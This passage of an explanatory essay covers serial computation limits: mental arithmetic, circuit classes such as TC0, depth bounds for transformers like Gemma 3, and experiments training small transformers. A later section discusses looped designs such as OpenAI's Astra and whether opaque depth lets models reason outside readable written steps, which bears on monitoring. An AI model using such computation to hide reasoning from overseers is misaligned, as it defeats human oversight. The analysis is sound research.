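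With their hands still, the students got 56 per cent of the sums right in silence but only 27 per cent while repeating the word. With tokens, they got 64 and 45 per cent right. The difference between sheet and tokens was significant only when the students were speaking, so the tokens helped most when working memory had the least spare capacity. The students also took longer with the tokens in that condition, 51 seconds compared with 42, which may explain some of the improvement.

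Students can move each token aside once they have counted it, so they don't have to remember which ones they have counted. They can also put 8 next to 7 and 9 next to 6 to make two fifteens, and then 30. Adding the eleven digits still takes ten additions, but the totals are easier to remember and to add to.

Users of a mental abacus first practise on a real one, a frame in which each column of beads stands for one digit, and then learn to imagine moving the beads. Frank and Barner (2012), in *Representing exact number visually using mental abacus*, tested children in India who had learned the technique and concluded that the children held the abacus in visual working memory as a series of separate columns. According to Discover's *A Mental Abacus Lets Math Whizzes Bypass Language*, users had no clear limit on how many numbers they could add, but their performance fell sharply when the numbers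 had more than three digits.

Mental abacus calculation separates working memory load from the number of sequential steps better than most experiments on ordinary mental arithmetic do. Adding more numbers lengthens the chain of steps but leaves the imagined abacus the same size, whereas numbers with more digits require more columns. Users seem to manage only three or four columns, which is close to the usual limits for visual memory.

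The technique mainly moves the load from verbal memory to visual memory. *Neural Plasticity following Abacus Training in Humans* describes a study in which three national champions in mental calculation could repeat far more digits than other people, but no more letters or names of fruit. In another study, experts could answer simple questions on other subjects while adding ten numbers of three to five digits, with no loss of speed or accuracy, but they found mathematical questions very difficult.

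Expert calculators can also use long-term memory as temporary storage. Chase and Ericsson proposed that experts link information to the current context as they store it, which lets them retrieve it almost as if it were still in working memory. Their cases included a mental calculator and a waiter who remembered orders. Ericsson and Kintsch developed a broader theory of "long-term working memory" in 1995. Delaney (2018) reviewed that theory and thought it still needed models that make adequate predictions. Under either theory, the calculator has to retain the same amount of information but holds less of it in working memory.

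Practice can shorten the chain as well. Staszewski trained two undergraduates in mental multiplication for at least 175 hours over three years, until they performed at the level of established experts. They found better ways to manage their memory and more efficient methods of calculation, and they memorised many products, which let them replace several steps with one retrieval. Ding and colleagues note that many Chinese pupils memorise facts such as 25 × 4 = 100 and 17 + 13 = 30. Someone who knows that 37 × 12 is 444 can find 37 × 48 by multiplying 444 by 4, without holding any partial products in memory.

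## Proofs about what a fixed number of layers can compute

A person checking whether 16 coins in a row show an odd number of heads will probably go along the row, updating a running answer. That takes 16 dependent steps and one place in working memory. They could instead split the row into eight pairs, decide whether each pair has an odd number of heads, and then combine neighbouring results in pairs. Two groups together have an odd number of heads exactly when one of them does and the other doesn't. Eight results become four, then two, then one, so this tree of pairs gives the answer in four rounds.

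As with adding numbers in pairs, the tree saves no time for a person working alone and gives them more to remember. They must hold eight results after the first round, or up to four if they finish each part of the row before starting the next. The tree better suits a transformer that must answer directly, because the transformer has a position for every coin and can work on all eight pairs in the same layer, but can do only as many dependent steps as its layers allow. For 1,000 coins, the tree needs ten rounds, compared with 1,000 steps for the running answer.

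*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan et al., 2026) compares both methods with an even shallower one, a single gate that receives every input at once. The gate works only if the answer depends on how many inputs have each value, not on their order. The coins meet that condition because it doesn't matter which ones show heads.

### Circuits of fixed depth

To prove that a transformer cannot do a task, researchers describe the transformer as a circuit, a network of gates that each take 0s and 1s as input and output one 0 or 1. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate if at least one is, and a majority gate if more than half are. A NOT gate reverses its single input, while the other gates can have any number of inputs. A problem belongs to the class TC0 if each input length *n* has a circuit that solves it, the depth of these circuits stays below one fixed number, and the number of gates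 grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*.

The coin question, which computer scientists call parity, is in TC0. Adding inputs that are always 0 or always 1 turns a majority gate into a test of whether at least *k* coins show heads. For 16 coins, 16 such gates can run in parallel, one for each *k* from 1 to 16. If there are five heads, the gates for one to five output 1 and the rest output 0. For each odd *k*, a gate in the next layer uses the outputs for *k* and *k* + 1 to test whether there are exactly *k* heads, and an OR gate combines the results. A longer row of coins needs more gates but no more layers.

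In 2023 William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that everything a transformer computes in one forward pass lies in TC0. As He and colleagues state it, the theorem covers any transformer that has a fixed number of layers and stores each number in O(log *n*) bits, a number that grows in proportion to the logarithm of the text's length. Each layer adds, multiplies and averages many short numbers. TC0 circuits can do all of this at a fixed depth, so a fixed number of layers also needs only a fixed depth.

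The number of bits assumed affects what a transformer can compute. With O(log *n*) bits, it can represent an average over all *n* positions accurately enough to count. If the number of bits is fixed, a forward pass falls into a smaller class, AC0, whose circuits have no majority gates. Mathematicians have proved that these circuits can't compute parity, and that on long random rows they do hardly better than chance. Real models don't fit either assumption exactly. The numbers inside Gemma 3 have 16 bits regardless of the length of the text, but 16 is also the base-2 logarithm of 65,536, so the two assumptions are hard to tell apart for texts of ordinary length.

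The theorem shows that a single forward pass cannot solve a task outside TC0 once the input is long enough. It does not show that a particular transformer can solve a task inside TC0. Such a task has a circuit of fixed depth, but the transformer may be too small to implement that circuit, or may never learn to.

### Arithmetic and parity

The table compares how a person would usually do five tasks with the depth of a method that suits a circuit.

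| Task | A person's usual method | Depth of a known shallow method |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of *n* coins | *n* steps, holding one item | Fixed |
| Adding two *n*-digit numbers | *n* columns, holding a carry and the digits so far | Fixed |
| Multiplying two *n*-digit numbers | About *n*² digit products, holding several items | Fixed |
| One ball under three cups, *n* swaps | *n* steps, holding one item | Fixed |
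| One ball under five cups, *n* swaps | *n* steps, holding one item | About log₂ *n* rounds |

A circuit can work out all the carries in an addition at once, without even using majority gates, because whether a column receives a carry depends only on the original digits. A column receives one if some column to its right adds up to 10 or more and every column in between adds up to exactly 9. In 4,637 + 2,365, the units add up to 12 and the tens and hundreds each add up to 9, so the thousands receive a carry. Addition looks serial because people pass the carry from column to column.

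Multiplication needs threshold gates. A circuit can form every product of two digits simultaneously, which for two ten-digit numbers means 100 products. It must then add them up, and adding many bits in the same column requires counting. Multiplication, division and sorting are all in TC0, so the circuit depth they need doesn't grow with the length of the input. Han's participants, however, got only 60 per cent of two-digit by two-digit multiplication problems right in their heads. Only experiments can show whether training leads a transformer to a shallow method.

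A transformer may struggle to learn a task even if the task is in TC0. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers* (Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of parity, such as whether a row of coins has an odd or even number of heads, which is in TC0 but is hard for transformers without written steps. The paper cites Hahn and Rofin (2024), who traced the difficulty to sensitivity. Turning over any one coin changes the answer, but in a row of 1,000 it changes the proportion of heads by only a thousandth. A transformer that computes parity from that proportion needs very finely adjusted weights, and Hahn and Rofin proved that such settings are isolated points among all the settings that training could reach. The difficulty is therefore in learning parity, and adding layers does not obviously remove it.

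### One ball under three cups and under five

Whether there are three cups or five matters a great deal for circuits, but a person following one ball holds one item in mind either way, the ball's current position.

With three cups, counting is enough to find the ball. Each swap exchanges the contents of two positions and leaves the third alone. If the positions are numbered 0, 1 and 2, the ball's old position, its new position and the untouched position always add up to a multiple of three. For example, if the swap exchanges 0 and 1, a ball at 0 moves to 1, and 0 + 1 + 2 = 3. If the ball is at the untouched position 2, the sum is 2 + 2 + 2 = 6. The new position is therefore minus the old one, minus the untouched one, up to a multiple of three. Because each swap reverses the sign of the old position, the final position depends only on where the ball started, how many swaps there were, and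 how often each position was untouched in odd-numbered and in even-numbered swaps. A circuit can compute all these totals in parallel, however many swaps there are.

A more elaborate form of counting works for four cups, the most that the adults and parrot in Pailian's study faced, but nobody has found one that works for five. The usual version of the problem asks for the order of all five objects after a series of shuffles, and Kraus and colleagues report that researchers believe it is outside TC0. The same belief extends even to questions about a single ball, because of a construction that David Barrington published in 1989.

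Barrington showed that shuffling five objects can carry out logical operations. Suppose shuffle A moves whatever is under cup 1 to cup 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4, 4 to 5, and 5 to 1. Shuffle B moves 1 to 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 4, 4 to 2, and 2 to 1. If we do A, do B, undo A, and then undo B, a ball that starts under cup 1 goes to 2, back to 1, then to 5, and ends under 3. If we leave out A and its undoing, B and its undoing cancel, and the ball ends where it began. The same happens if we leave out B and its undoing. So if one input bit determines whether we include A and its undoing, and another does the same for B, the ball ends under cup 3 when both bits are 1 and under cup 1 otherwise. Its final position therefore gives the AND of the two bits.

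The combined shuffle also moves all five cups round in a single cycle, as A and B do. Once the cups are relabelled, it can therefore replace A or B in a longer list that computes a larger formula. Adding one fixed shuffle at the end gives a NOT, and OR can be built from AND and NOT. Each level of gates makes the list at most four times as long, so a circuit of depth log₂ *n* becomes a list of at most about *n*² shuffles. Computer scientists call such a list a branching program of width five.

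The class NC1 contains the problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve with a depth proportional to the logarithm of the input length. Barrington's construction turns any such circuit and its input into a list of shuffles of five cups, and the circuit's output can be read from whether a ball under one cup has left its starting place. Each shuffle can be done as four swaps, so swaps alone are enough. If a circuit of fixed depth could follow the ball through lists of any length, every problem in NC1 would be in TC0. The claim that five cups are too much for a fixed number of layers therefore depends on the two classes being different. Most researchers think they are, but He and colleagues still list the question as open.

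With three cups, Barrington's trick fails at the second level. Doing two different swaps and then undoing them in the same order leaves a rotation of all three cups. But the order of two rotations doesn't matter, so doing both and then undoing both changes nothing, and the trick can't build a larger formula.

### Sequences that need only a few more layers

A tree of pairs works for the five cups too. Any two successive shuffles equal one shuffle, so a circuit can reduce 16 shuffles to eight, then four, two and one. In 2022 Bingbin Liu and colleagues proved that transformers can use such shortcuts for any process with a fixed set of states, if their number of layers grows in proportion to the logarithm of the sequence's length. Merrill and Sabharwal showed in 2025 that transformers whose depth grows this slowly can solve several problems that, under the usual conjectures, fixed-depth transformers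 cannot.

The tree has to keep more information than the answer requires. When a circuit combines the ninth and tenth shuffles, it has not yet computed where the ball will be before them, so the result must record where each of the five cups would go. A person who follows the ball from the beginning never needs that record. Someone without paper could not remember eight such records, but they are a small amount of information for a transformer.

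Combining shuffles in pairs takes ten rounds for a thousand shuffles and 20 for a million. If a transformer could do one round per layer, 30 layers would be enough for about a billion shuffles, far more than any current model can take in at once. A fixed number of layers must eventually fail, according to the proof, but a real model could still succeed on every input it will ever receive. TC0 alone therefore can't explain why a model with dozens of layers loses track of a ball after 20 swaps. More likely, training produced a method closer to updating a running answer after each swap than to combining the swaps in a tree.

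### The ceiling of a task

The results so far also concern the worst case. A problem is outside TC0 if every shallow circuit gets *some* inputs wrong, and a model could still be right nearly always. He and colleagues therefore define the "ceiling" of a task as the best accuracy that any shallow circuit can reach on inputs drawn from a given distribution. For a depth *d* and a size exponent *s*, it is

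shallowₙ(*d*, *s*) = sup Pr[*C*(*x*) = *y*(*x*)],

where *x* is a random input of length *n*, *y*(*x*) is the correct answer, and *C* ranges over all circuits with a depth of at most *d* and at most *n*^*s* gates. One has to fix *d* and *s* first, because for any single length a large enough circuit could be a table of every answer.

The ceiling on a shallow circuit's accuracy depends on the task. For parity, it is one. For a random sequence of shuffles of five objects, where each shuffle amounts to an even number of swaps, there are 60 possible results. The ceiling is then 1/60 plus a term that shrinks to zero as the sequence gets longer, so no shallow circuit does appreciably better than guessing on long sequences. If odd shuffles are also allowed, there are 120 possible results, but a circuit can rule out half of them by computing whether the total number of swaps is odd or even. The 1/60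 figure depends on a slightly stronger form of the conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ.

Random sequences are as hard as the worst ones because anyone can disguise a particular sequence as a random one. The method is to insert a random shuffle and the shuffle that undoes it between each pair of neighbours, merge each with the original shuffle next to it, and add one more random shuffle at each end. The new sequence looks completely random, but its result differs from the original only by the two shuffles at the ends, which are known. If a shallow circuit did slightly better than chance on random sequences, one could give it many disguised copies of a hard sequence and compare its answers to work out the right one. This takes only a fixed extra depth, so a shallow circuit could solve the hard sequences too, contrary to the conjecture.

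He and colleagues derive a "Necessity" theorem from the ceiling. Suppose a transformer writes out its steps, and before it answers, someone replaces them with text that doesn't depend on their content, such as filler tokens or the question again. The model's accuracy then can't exceed the task's ceiling, however its developers trained it. The replacement discards everything the model worked out while writing, so only two things can affect the answer: the shallow procedure that produced the replacement and the forward pass that reads it. Two fixed-depth circuits in a row form another fixed-depth circuit, so the ceiling still applies. The same is true for any fixed number of passes, so the limit also covers answers of several tokens, as long as the number of tokens doesn't grow with the input.

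Filler tokens give a model more positions to compute in, within the same few layers. They can help with a task that splits into many parallel parts. On a task with a ceiling below one, they cannot replace written steps once the input is long enough.

A second theorem shows that if a shallow circuit could imitate a model's written steps, the model's accuracy could exceed the ceiling by no more than the statistical difference between the imitation and the real steps. A model that does much better than the ceiling must therefore write steps that build on one another, over a number of rounds that grows with the input's length. Training a model to fit its reasoning into ten tokens, however long the problem, can't work on such a task.

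Checking steps can take far fewer layers than producing them. If a model has written the arrangement of the five cups after each shuffle, a single pass can check all the lines at once, because each line depends only on the line before it and one shuffle. This fails if the model skips steps, because the checker would then have to redo the missing work between two lines.

### Written steps on longer problems than in training

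A transformer that writes enough steps can, in principle, carry out any computation that a computer can. Kraus and colleagues ask whether a model that learns a task from short examples will also succeed on longer ones. They prove that, with a fixed vocabulary and the usual ways of encoding positions, success on longer problems is guaranteed only for tasks in TC0, even when the model writes out its steps. The proof assumes an idealised form of learning and applies when test problems can be much longer than those in training. A developer can still train a model on examples as long as the problems it will face.

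Part of the difficulty is finding things in the model's own notes. If a variable has had five values, all five are in the text, and the model has to use the latest. Kraus and colleagues show that transformers don't reliably generalize to longer inputs when picking out the last occurrence or copying long strings with repeated parts. People in Venturino's experiment also tended to give outdated values, but they had to remember the values, whereas a transformer has them in its input.

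Kraus and colleagues solve both problems by changing the notation. They give each storage place its own "signpost" token and have the model write down changes, such as "from red to blue", instead of values. If the first setting also counts as a change, a variable's current colour is the one it has changed *to* one more time than it has changed *from*. The model can then find the colour by counting instead of searching for the latest entry. They prove that, with an unlimited supply of signposts, a transformer can learn to simulate any computer program in a way that extends to longer runs. So it matters how a model lays out its written steps, as well as whether it writes any.

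### A bound on chains of look-ups

The results on five cups depend on an unproved conjecture, but in 2024 Chen, Peng and Wu proved a limit without relying on one. It applies to function composition, a chain of lookups in which each uses the result of the one before and all the facts appear in the prompt. For example, the prompt might list each employee's manager, then each manager's office, then each office's city, and the question might be which city a certain employee's manager works in.

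Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, gives the theorem as follows. A transformer with *L* layers fails at composing *L* functions in sequence whenever

*H* × *d* × *p* ≤ *n*^(2^(−4*L*)),

where *H* is the number of attention heads in each layer, *d* is how many numbers each head handles, *p* is the number of bits per number, and *n* is the length of the prompt. (An attention head is one of the parallel units that carry information between positions.) The left side measures how much information a layer can bring to one position. Written steps let the model do one composition at a time, which makes the task far easier.

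The exponent makes the right side grow extremely slowly. Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, has 28 layers and a left side of 57,344. Kurtulush calculates that the bound applies to it only when the prompt reaches about 10^(10^34.4) tokens. For the 64-layer Qwen-2.5-32B, the figure is 10^(10^77.8). Even a one-layer model with the same left side as Qwen-2.5-7B would need a prompt of about 10^76 tokens. Kurtulush therefore treats the theorem as a reason to test models with and without written steps, and doesn't use it to predict their scores. A real model may well fail at long chains of look-ups, but this bound would not explain the failure.

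### Depth bounds for actual models

Another approach is to count the operations on the longest path through a particular model. Brown-Cohen and colleagues did this for Gemma 3 and found upper bounds of 4,490 operations for the model with one billion parameters, 6,206 for four billion, 8,754 for 12 billion and 11,662 for the largest, with 27 billion. These are upper bounds because another circuit might compute the same function with a shorter path, and finding the shortest is generally infeasible.

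Bigger models aren't always deeper. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also designed a "mixture-of-experts" model that has 91 billion parameters but uses only 11 billion for each token. Their automatic calculator, which overestimates depth by about 28 per cent compared with calculation by hand, gave a depth of 4,096 operations for this model and 11,268 for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma.

*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) counts depth differently. It allows each gate to compute any function of two 32-bit values, so a multiplication and the addition after it can count as one operation. By this measure, the smallest Gemma 3 has a depth of at most 1,954, less than half of Brown-Cohen's figure for the same model. Comparisons between models are therefore meaningful only if both numbers come from the same method.

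For a standard transformer, Sheffield and colleagues give the approximation

depth ≈ *L* × (4⌈log₂ *d*⌉ + ⌈log₂ *S*⌉ + 17),

where *L* is the number of layers, *d* is now the number of values at each position, *S* is the number of tokens, and the brackets mean rounding up. The logarithms come from trees like the one for the coins, since a circuit can add *d* numbers in about log₂ *d* rounds. A model with 80 layers, 8,192 values per position and 131,072 tokens would have a depth of about 6,880. Doubling the length of the text adds 80 operations and doubling the width adds 320, but doubling the number of layers doubles the total.

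Depth has grown slowly. Sheffield and colleagues find that among open models it rises roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters in use. If developers keep increasing training computation fivefold each year, and divide it between parameters and data as they have tended to, depth should grow by a factor of about 1.22 a year and double every three to four years. No open model that reasons in text has a depth of more than 17,000 operations. Some of the highest figures are misleading. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 12,200 operations come from a routine that repeatedly rescales groups of 16 numbers and does almost nothing that could count as reasoning.

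In a transformer, information passes between positions only through attention, once per layer. The smallest Gemma 3 has 26 layers, so a chain in which each step needs a result from another position can have at most 26 such transfers. A path of several thousand operations would be long enough to keep a running answer for 1,000 coins if the model could arrange the operations freely. Because it can't, the number of layers is a more useful guide than the number of operations for state tracking and look-ups in a text.

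Even that limit may be too loose to offer much reassurance about what a model can do without writing. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a post from September 2026, quotes the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, who had asked experts in circuit complexity about such arguments. They agreed that a bound on depth is of little use unless it is very low, and Irving doesn't consider a depth in the hundreds a real bound. The tree for the five cups supports this view, because it shows how much a few dozen layers can compute when a task has a shallow method.

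### Looped and latent-state designs

All these figures assume that information can return from the last layer to the first only as a token. One of the two main ways to relax this assumption is to use a looped transformer, which runs a block of layers several times with the same weights before it produces a token. Repeating the whole stack *k* times multiplies the depth by *k*, so 60 layers used twice have the same depth as 120 layers used once. The machine-learning writer Raschka points out that reusing layers adds hidden computation before the next token, just as ordinary extra layers do.

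Latent-state models, such as Meta's experimental COCONUT system, instead feed the numbers from their last layer back into the first. Sheffield and colleagues calculate the total depth by multiplying the depth of one pass by the number of these steps, so 1,000 steps would increase the depth of the smallest Gemma 3 from about 2,000 operations to about two million. Each step can also pass on far more information than a token does.

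Neither change removes the limit. He and colleagues prove that a fixed number of loops or latent steps is still a shallow circuit, and that the number of steps a model needs grows with the input, whether or not anyone can read those steps. But that number can grow slowly. To follow the ball under five cups, a looped transformer would need only about one more loop each time the number of shuffles doubled.

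The question became practical in September 2026, when The Information reported that OpenAI had built its Astra model with loops. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model…*, describes the loops as part of the architecture. OpenAI researchers said they had limited the technique so that people could still read the model's reasoning. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the depth of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4".

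OpenAI has not published the depth of GPT-4, so the statement gives only a ratio. At the rate Sheffield and colleagues estimate, a factor of two corresponds to three or four years of ordinary scaling. They also suggest the models just before Astra may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessors. Doubling the depth doubles the number of steps a model can take when it keeps a running answer, but squares the length of the sequence it can handle when it combines partial results in a tree.

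Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected that Pachocki's statement would also be true if the number of loops were adjustable and OpenAI had set it low for now. The post on Astra's architecture includes a guess that the model uses three or four loops, but this isn't based on inside information. According to the same post, researchers trained Huginn, the deepest looped model in the academic literature, with up to 32 loops and then ran it with 64. Later looped models have used far fewer, according to an AI-written literature summary in the post, with four in Ouro and two in Loopie, the largest so far. It isn't clear whether a frontier model would benefit from many more.

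Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* later described OpenAI's change as letting models think longer before each token of their written reasoning. If so, how much a model can work out between tokens will depend on how many loops it runs as well as how many layers it has. OpenAI has not disclosed either number for Astra.

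## Small transformers trained on a single serial task

When a large language model gets a long calculation wrong, the cause may be too few layers, too few similar training examples, or a poor method learned in training. Outsiders can rarely tell which, because they don't know what was in the training data. Researchers therefore also train small transformers from scratch on one artificial task. They know how many dependent steps the task takes, they generate every training example, and they can change the number of layers while keeping everything else the same.

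### Products of shuffles

He and colleagues tested their ceiling theorem on shuffles of five objects. Each input was a random list of shuffles, with one token per shuffle, and the model had to name the single shuffle that has the same effect as the whole list. They used only shuffles that amount to an even number of swaps, which leaves 60 possible answers, so a random guess is right 1.7 per cent of the time. For each list length, mainly from 8 to 128 shuffles, they trained separate models with two, four or eight layers.

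Models that learned to write the combined result after every shuffle reached 100 per cent accuracy at all these lengths. When He and colleagues replaced the finished steps with filler tokens, random tokens or a fixed template, accuracy fell to between 1.5 and 1.9 per cent, as the theorem predicts.

But the fall alone is weak evidence about depth. It was just as large on a control task that has 60 possible answers and amounts to adding minutes on a clock, which a shallow circuit can do. Once a model has learned to read the answer from its written steps, nothing in training pushes it to learn another way of finding it.

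Models that never wrote out steps provide better evidence. He and colleagues trained such models to predict the correct running result at every position in the list, then measured how far along the list the models stayed at least 90 per cent accurate.

| Layers | Shuffles tracked |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 8 |
| 4 | About 30 |
| 8 | About 110 |

Longer lists did not raise these figures for the smaller models. Accuracy on the final answer collapsed at 16 shuffles with two layers and at 64 with four, while the eight-layer model still got 88.6 per cent of the 64-shuffle lists right. Doubling the layers roughly quadrupled the number of shuffles tracked, which is more than the doubling expected if a model updates a running answer and less than the squaring expected if it combines shuffles in a tree of pairs. The figure for eight layers is close to the longest list in the comparison, so it may be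 too low.

Some of the other failures can't be due to depth. He and colleagues trained four-layer models to write only every second result, or fewer, and all of them stayed at chance. Writing every second result means combining two new shuffles with the last written result, yet a model of the same size could track 30 shuffles without writing anything. Models trained on the final answer alone, with no running results as targets, learned nothing and failed even to add eight numbers on the 60-minute clock.

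A second control task also had 60 possible answers and a known shallow method. On lists of 128 elements, models without written steps almost always narrowed the answer to four candidates and then guessed among them, so they were right a quarter of the time. A transformer may thus be able to represent a method that training doesn't find.

### Four-digit multiplication

Multiplication is a familiar example of this gap, since a circuit of fixed depth can multiply numbers of any length. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained a two-layer transformer on 80,800 examples of multiplying two four-digit numbers, with the digits written from right to left. The model got about 81 per cent of the digits right but only about one per cent of the whole products. A model with 12 layers did no better.

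The same two-layer design succeeded when trained with a method that Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) introduced in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*. At first, every training example includes the partial products and running totals between the question and the answer. At each later stage, the trainer deletes a few more tokens from the beginning of these steps, until only the question and the answer remain. With eight tokens removed per stage, the two-layer model learned to answer all 1,000 test problems correctly without writing out any steps. Deng and colleagues had used the method to train GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model, to multiply nine-digit numbers with up to 99 per cent accuracy.

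To see what ordinary training missed, number the digits of each factor from the right, starting at 0. The value needed at position *k* of the answer is

*ĉ*ₖ = (sum of all *a*ᵢ × *b*ⱼ with *i* + *j* = *k*) + the carry from position *k* − 1.

The last digit of *ĉ*ₖ goes into the answer and the rest is the next carry. For 37 × 48, *ĉ*₀ is 7 × 8 = 56, which gives 6 and a carry of 5. Then *ĉ*₁ is 7 × 4 + 3 × 8 + 5 = 57, which gives 7 and a carry of 5, and *ĉ*₂ is 3 × 4 + 5 = 17. The answer is 1,776. After the transformer writes the 6, the carry of 5 can't be recovered from that digit, so the next pass has to compute it again from the original numbers.

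The middle digits of an eight-digit product depend on the most pairs of digits. With ordinary training, the model soon learned the two rightmost digits and the leftmost one, and later the third from the right. It never learned the other four. Bai and colleagues concluded that training had got stuck at a solution that doesn't use some of the distant digits that the middle ones depend on.

In the successful model, by contrast, each attention head in the first layer picks out one digit from each factor and stores information about the pair at some position in the text. The second layer then collects the pairs relevant to the next output digit. These steps form a shallow tree, in which the model prepares many digit products at once.

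Bai and colleagues checked their diagnosis by training another two-layer model without any written steps, but with a second training target that required some of the second-layer heads to predict *ĉ*ₖ at each position of the answer. The model reached 99 per cent accuracy. Two layers were therefore enough for four-digit multiplication, and ordinary training had lacked information about the intermediate values. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* gives a theoretical reason why removing steps gradually can help. For tasks such as parity, showing the steps reduces the number of examples a model needs from exponential to polynomial, and the paper proves that models trained by gradual removal keep this advantage.

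Other training recipes also work. Wei (2026) reports in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* that Qiu and colleagues raised accuracy on five-digit multiplication from zero to 99.9 per cent by combining techniques such as starting with shorter numbers and reversing the order of the output. Bai and colleagues cite a two-billion-parameter model that reached 95 per cent on multiplication after ordinary fine-tuning. The failure of their 12-layer model therefore shows only that one training recipe failed at a small scale.

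Wei argues that multiplication seems to need distant digits only because of how researchers lay out the problem. Wei arranged the products of all pairs of binary digits in a grid and trained a 321-parameter network to update each cell from its immediate neighbours. The network trained on numbers of two to six bits, yet it made no errors on a test sample of 4,096-bit numbers.

The network took 4,106 rounds of updates to complete the long multiplication, far more than a transformer's layers allow when it answers directly. Wei supplied all the digit products in advance and showed the network the correct next grid at every training step. The experiment shows that long multiplication consists of easy local steps, but a two-layer model still has to combine information from distant digits within those two layers.

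### Chains of facts

A chain of look-ups is harder to shorten than multiplication if each fact is needed to find the next. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained a 12-layer GPT-2-style transformer on invented facts about 500 people, using 20 kinds of relation. One such fact was "Jennifer's instructor is Robert". The training data also included questions that combined facts, such as who the teacher of Jennifer's instructor is. The test questions combined the same facts in new ways, and the model had to answer without writing out intermediate steps.

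After training on 20,000 two-hop questions, the model answered 99.9 per cent of new ones correctly. With the same number of three-hop or four-hop questions, its accuracy stayed close to chance. It needed 200,000 questions to reach 95 per cent on three hops. On four hops, it reached only 6 per cent with a million questions and needed two million to master the task. Pretrained GPT-2 Small needed similar amounts of data, and so did larger models, with up to 770 million parameters, that Yao and colleagues trained from scratch on a smaller set of facts.

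Yao and colleagues describe this growth in training data as exponential, though they tested only two, three and four hops. The number of possible questions also multiplies by 20 with each hop, from 40,000 to 800,000 to 16 million. The training sets that worked contained a half, a quarter and an eighth of these questions, so the share needed for training fell as the chains got longer.

The number of combinations seems to matter more than the length of the chain. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation for each of the first two hops, the model learned four-hop questions from the original 20,000 examples. Training the model on two-hop questions first, then three-hop and finally four-hop ones also reduced the number of four-hop questions it needed from two million to 100,000. Mixing in the easier questions from the start helped much less.

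Longer chains also required more layers. The table gives the percentage accuracy of shallower models that Yao and colleagues trained on a smaller set of facts, with enough data for a 12-layer model to succeed.

| Hops | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31 | 96 | 97 | 100 |
| 3 | 13 | 55 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 25 | 38 | 83 | 95 |

Each extra hop took roughly one more layer. Yao and colleagues altered the numbers inside the trained 12-layer model and found that its early layers looked up the first person in the chain and later layers looked up the next ones in order. They also proved that *k* hops require at least *k*/(8*pdH*) layers in the worst case, where *p* is the number of bits per number, *d* the number of values at each position and *H* the number of attention heads. The proof assumes that the person named in the question does not affect where the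 model directs its attention. For GPT-2 Small with 16-bit numbers, this minimum rises above one layer only after more than a million hops, so the experiment is a far better guide to the depth that trained models need.

### Models that reuse their layers

If a hop takes about one layer, a model that can reuse its layers should be able to follow longer chains. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (Chen, 2026) tested a transformer that applies a single layer repeatedly, for a number of "thinking steps" set by the experimenter. In one task, the model had to determine whether a path of one-way links led from one point in a network to another. Training used paths of up to five hops, with five to eight thinking steps.

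The model solved paths of up to eight hops almost perfectly when it had at least as many thinking steps as hops. With one step fewer, its accuracy fell to 50 per cent, which is chance. The threshold is sharp because Chen designed the model so that each point receives information only from points directly linked to it. Information from the start of an eight-hop path therefore cannot reach the end in seven steps, however well the model is trained.

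Enough steps did not guarantee success, though. At ten hops the model performed at chance even with 20 steps. A wider version averaged 84 per cent at ten hops but failed at twelve. An ordinary transformer with a fixed number of layers scored 77 per cent at six hops and was at chance by eight.

Chen also used two tasks without the restriction on links, and accuracy on these rose gradually with the number of steps. On nested true-or-false expressions, the model was trained on depths up to eight and still scored above 90 per cent at a depth of 14. On family relationships described in shuffled sentences, accuracy on chains of five was 70 per cent with one step and 82 per cent with 12, but on chains of nine the model did little better than guessing. Fixed-depth transformers with four to six times as many parameters did about as well on both tasks.

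Chen's network model got worse when Chen trained it to give the final answer after every thinking step. It could no longer solve ten-hop paths. After a single step, it answered about 65 per cent of twelve-hop questions correctly, although it could not yet have the relevant information, so it must have been relying on clues such as how many links the network had. The running results that helped He's models were values that a model could already compute at that position, but Chen's targets required an answer before the relevant information was available.

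Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Not All Thinking Is Created Equal*, compared written steps with latent steps, in which the last layer's output is fed directly back into the first layer. They trained five versions of a four-layer transformer to follow a chain of statements such as "A is B" and choose which of two candidates it led to. The chains had three to six hops in training and seven to twelve in the main test. The two latent versions did best on the longer chains. The version that wrote out its steps did worst on them, although it had been accurate on the shorter ones.

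Written steps did not help because the model chose the wrong ones. When several statements applied to the starting point, it tended to pick the next item by its number of connections, a cue that had often worked in training. Changing those connections changed both the first step it wrote and its final answer. This problem did not arise for He's models with written steps, because each was tested at the length it was trained on and had only one possible next step to write.

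The best latent version used six latent steps for chains of up to twelve hops, and its accuracy barely changed with five or seven steps. On the longest chains, it must have covered more than one hop per step, which is possible because each latent step passes through four layers. The rate of one hop per thinking step in Chen's network task therefore does not apply to all models that reuse their layers.

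Latent steps also do not guarantee that a model works through every intermediate result. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (Liang and Pan, 2026) studied a three-layer model that learned to replace written steps with six latent ones. Each hop of the task multiplied the current number by a new input, added 1 and kept the remainder after division by 50. With two or three hops, Liang and Pan could read all the intermediate results from the latent steps. From four hops on, they could usually read only the last one or two. Giving the model up to 20 latent steps on a 31-hop task did not reliably let them read more.

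A model can often ignore much of what came earlier because the answer depends mainly on the last few inputs. Of the multipliers from 1 to 49, 29 share a factor with 50, so multiplying by them erases some information about the current number. Multiplying by 10, for example, leaves only five possible remainders modulo 50.

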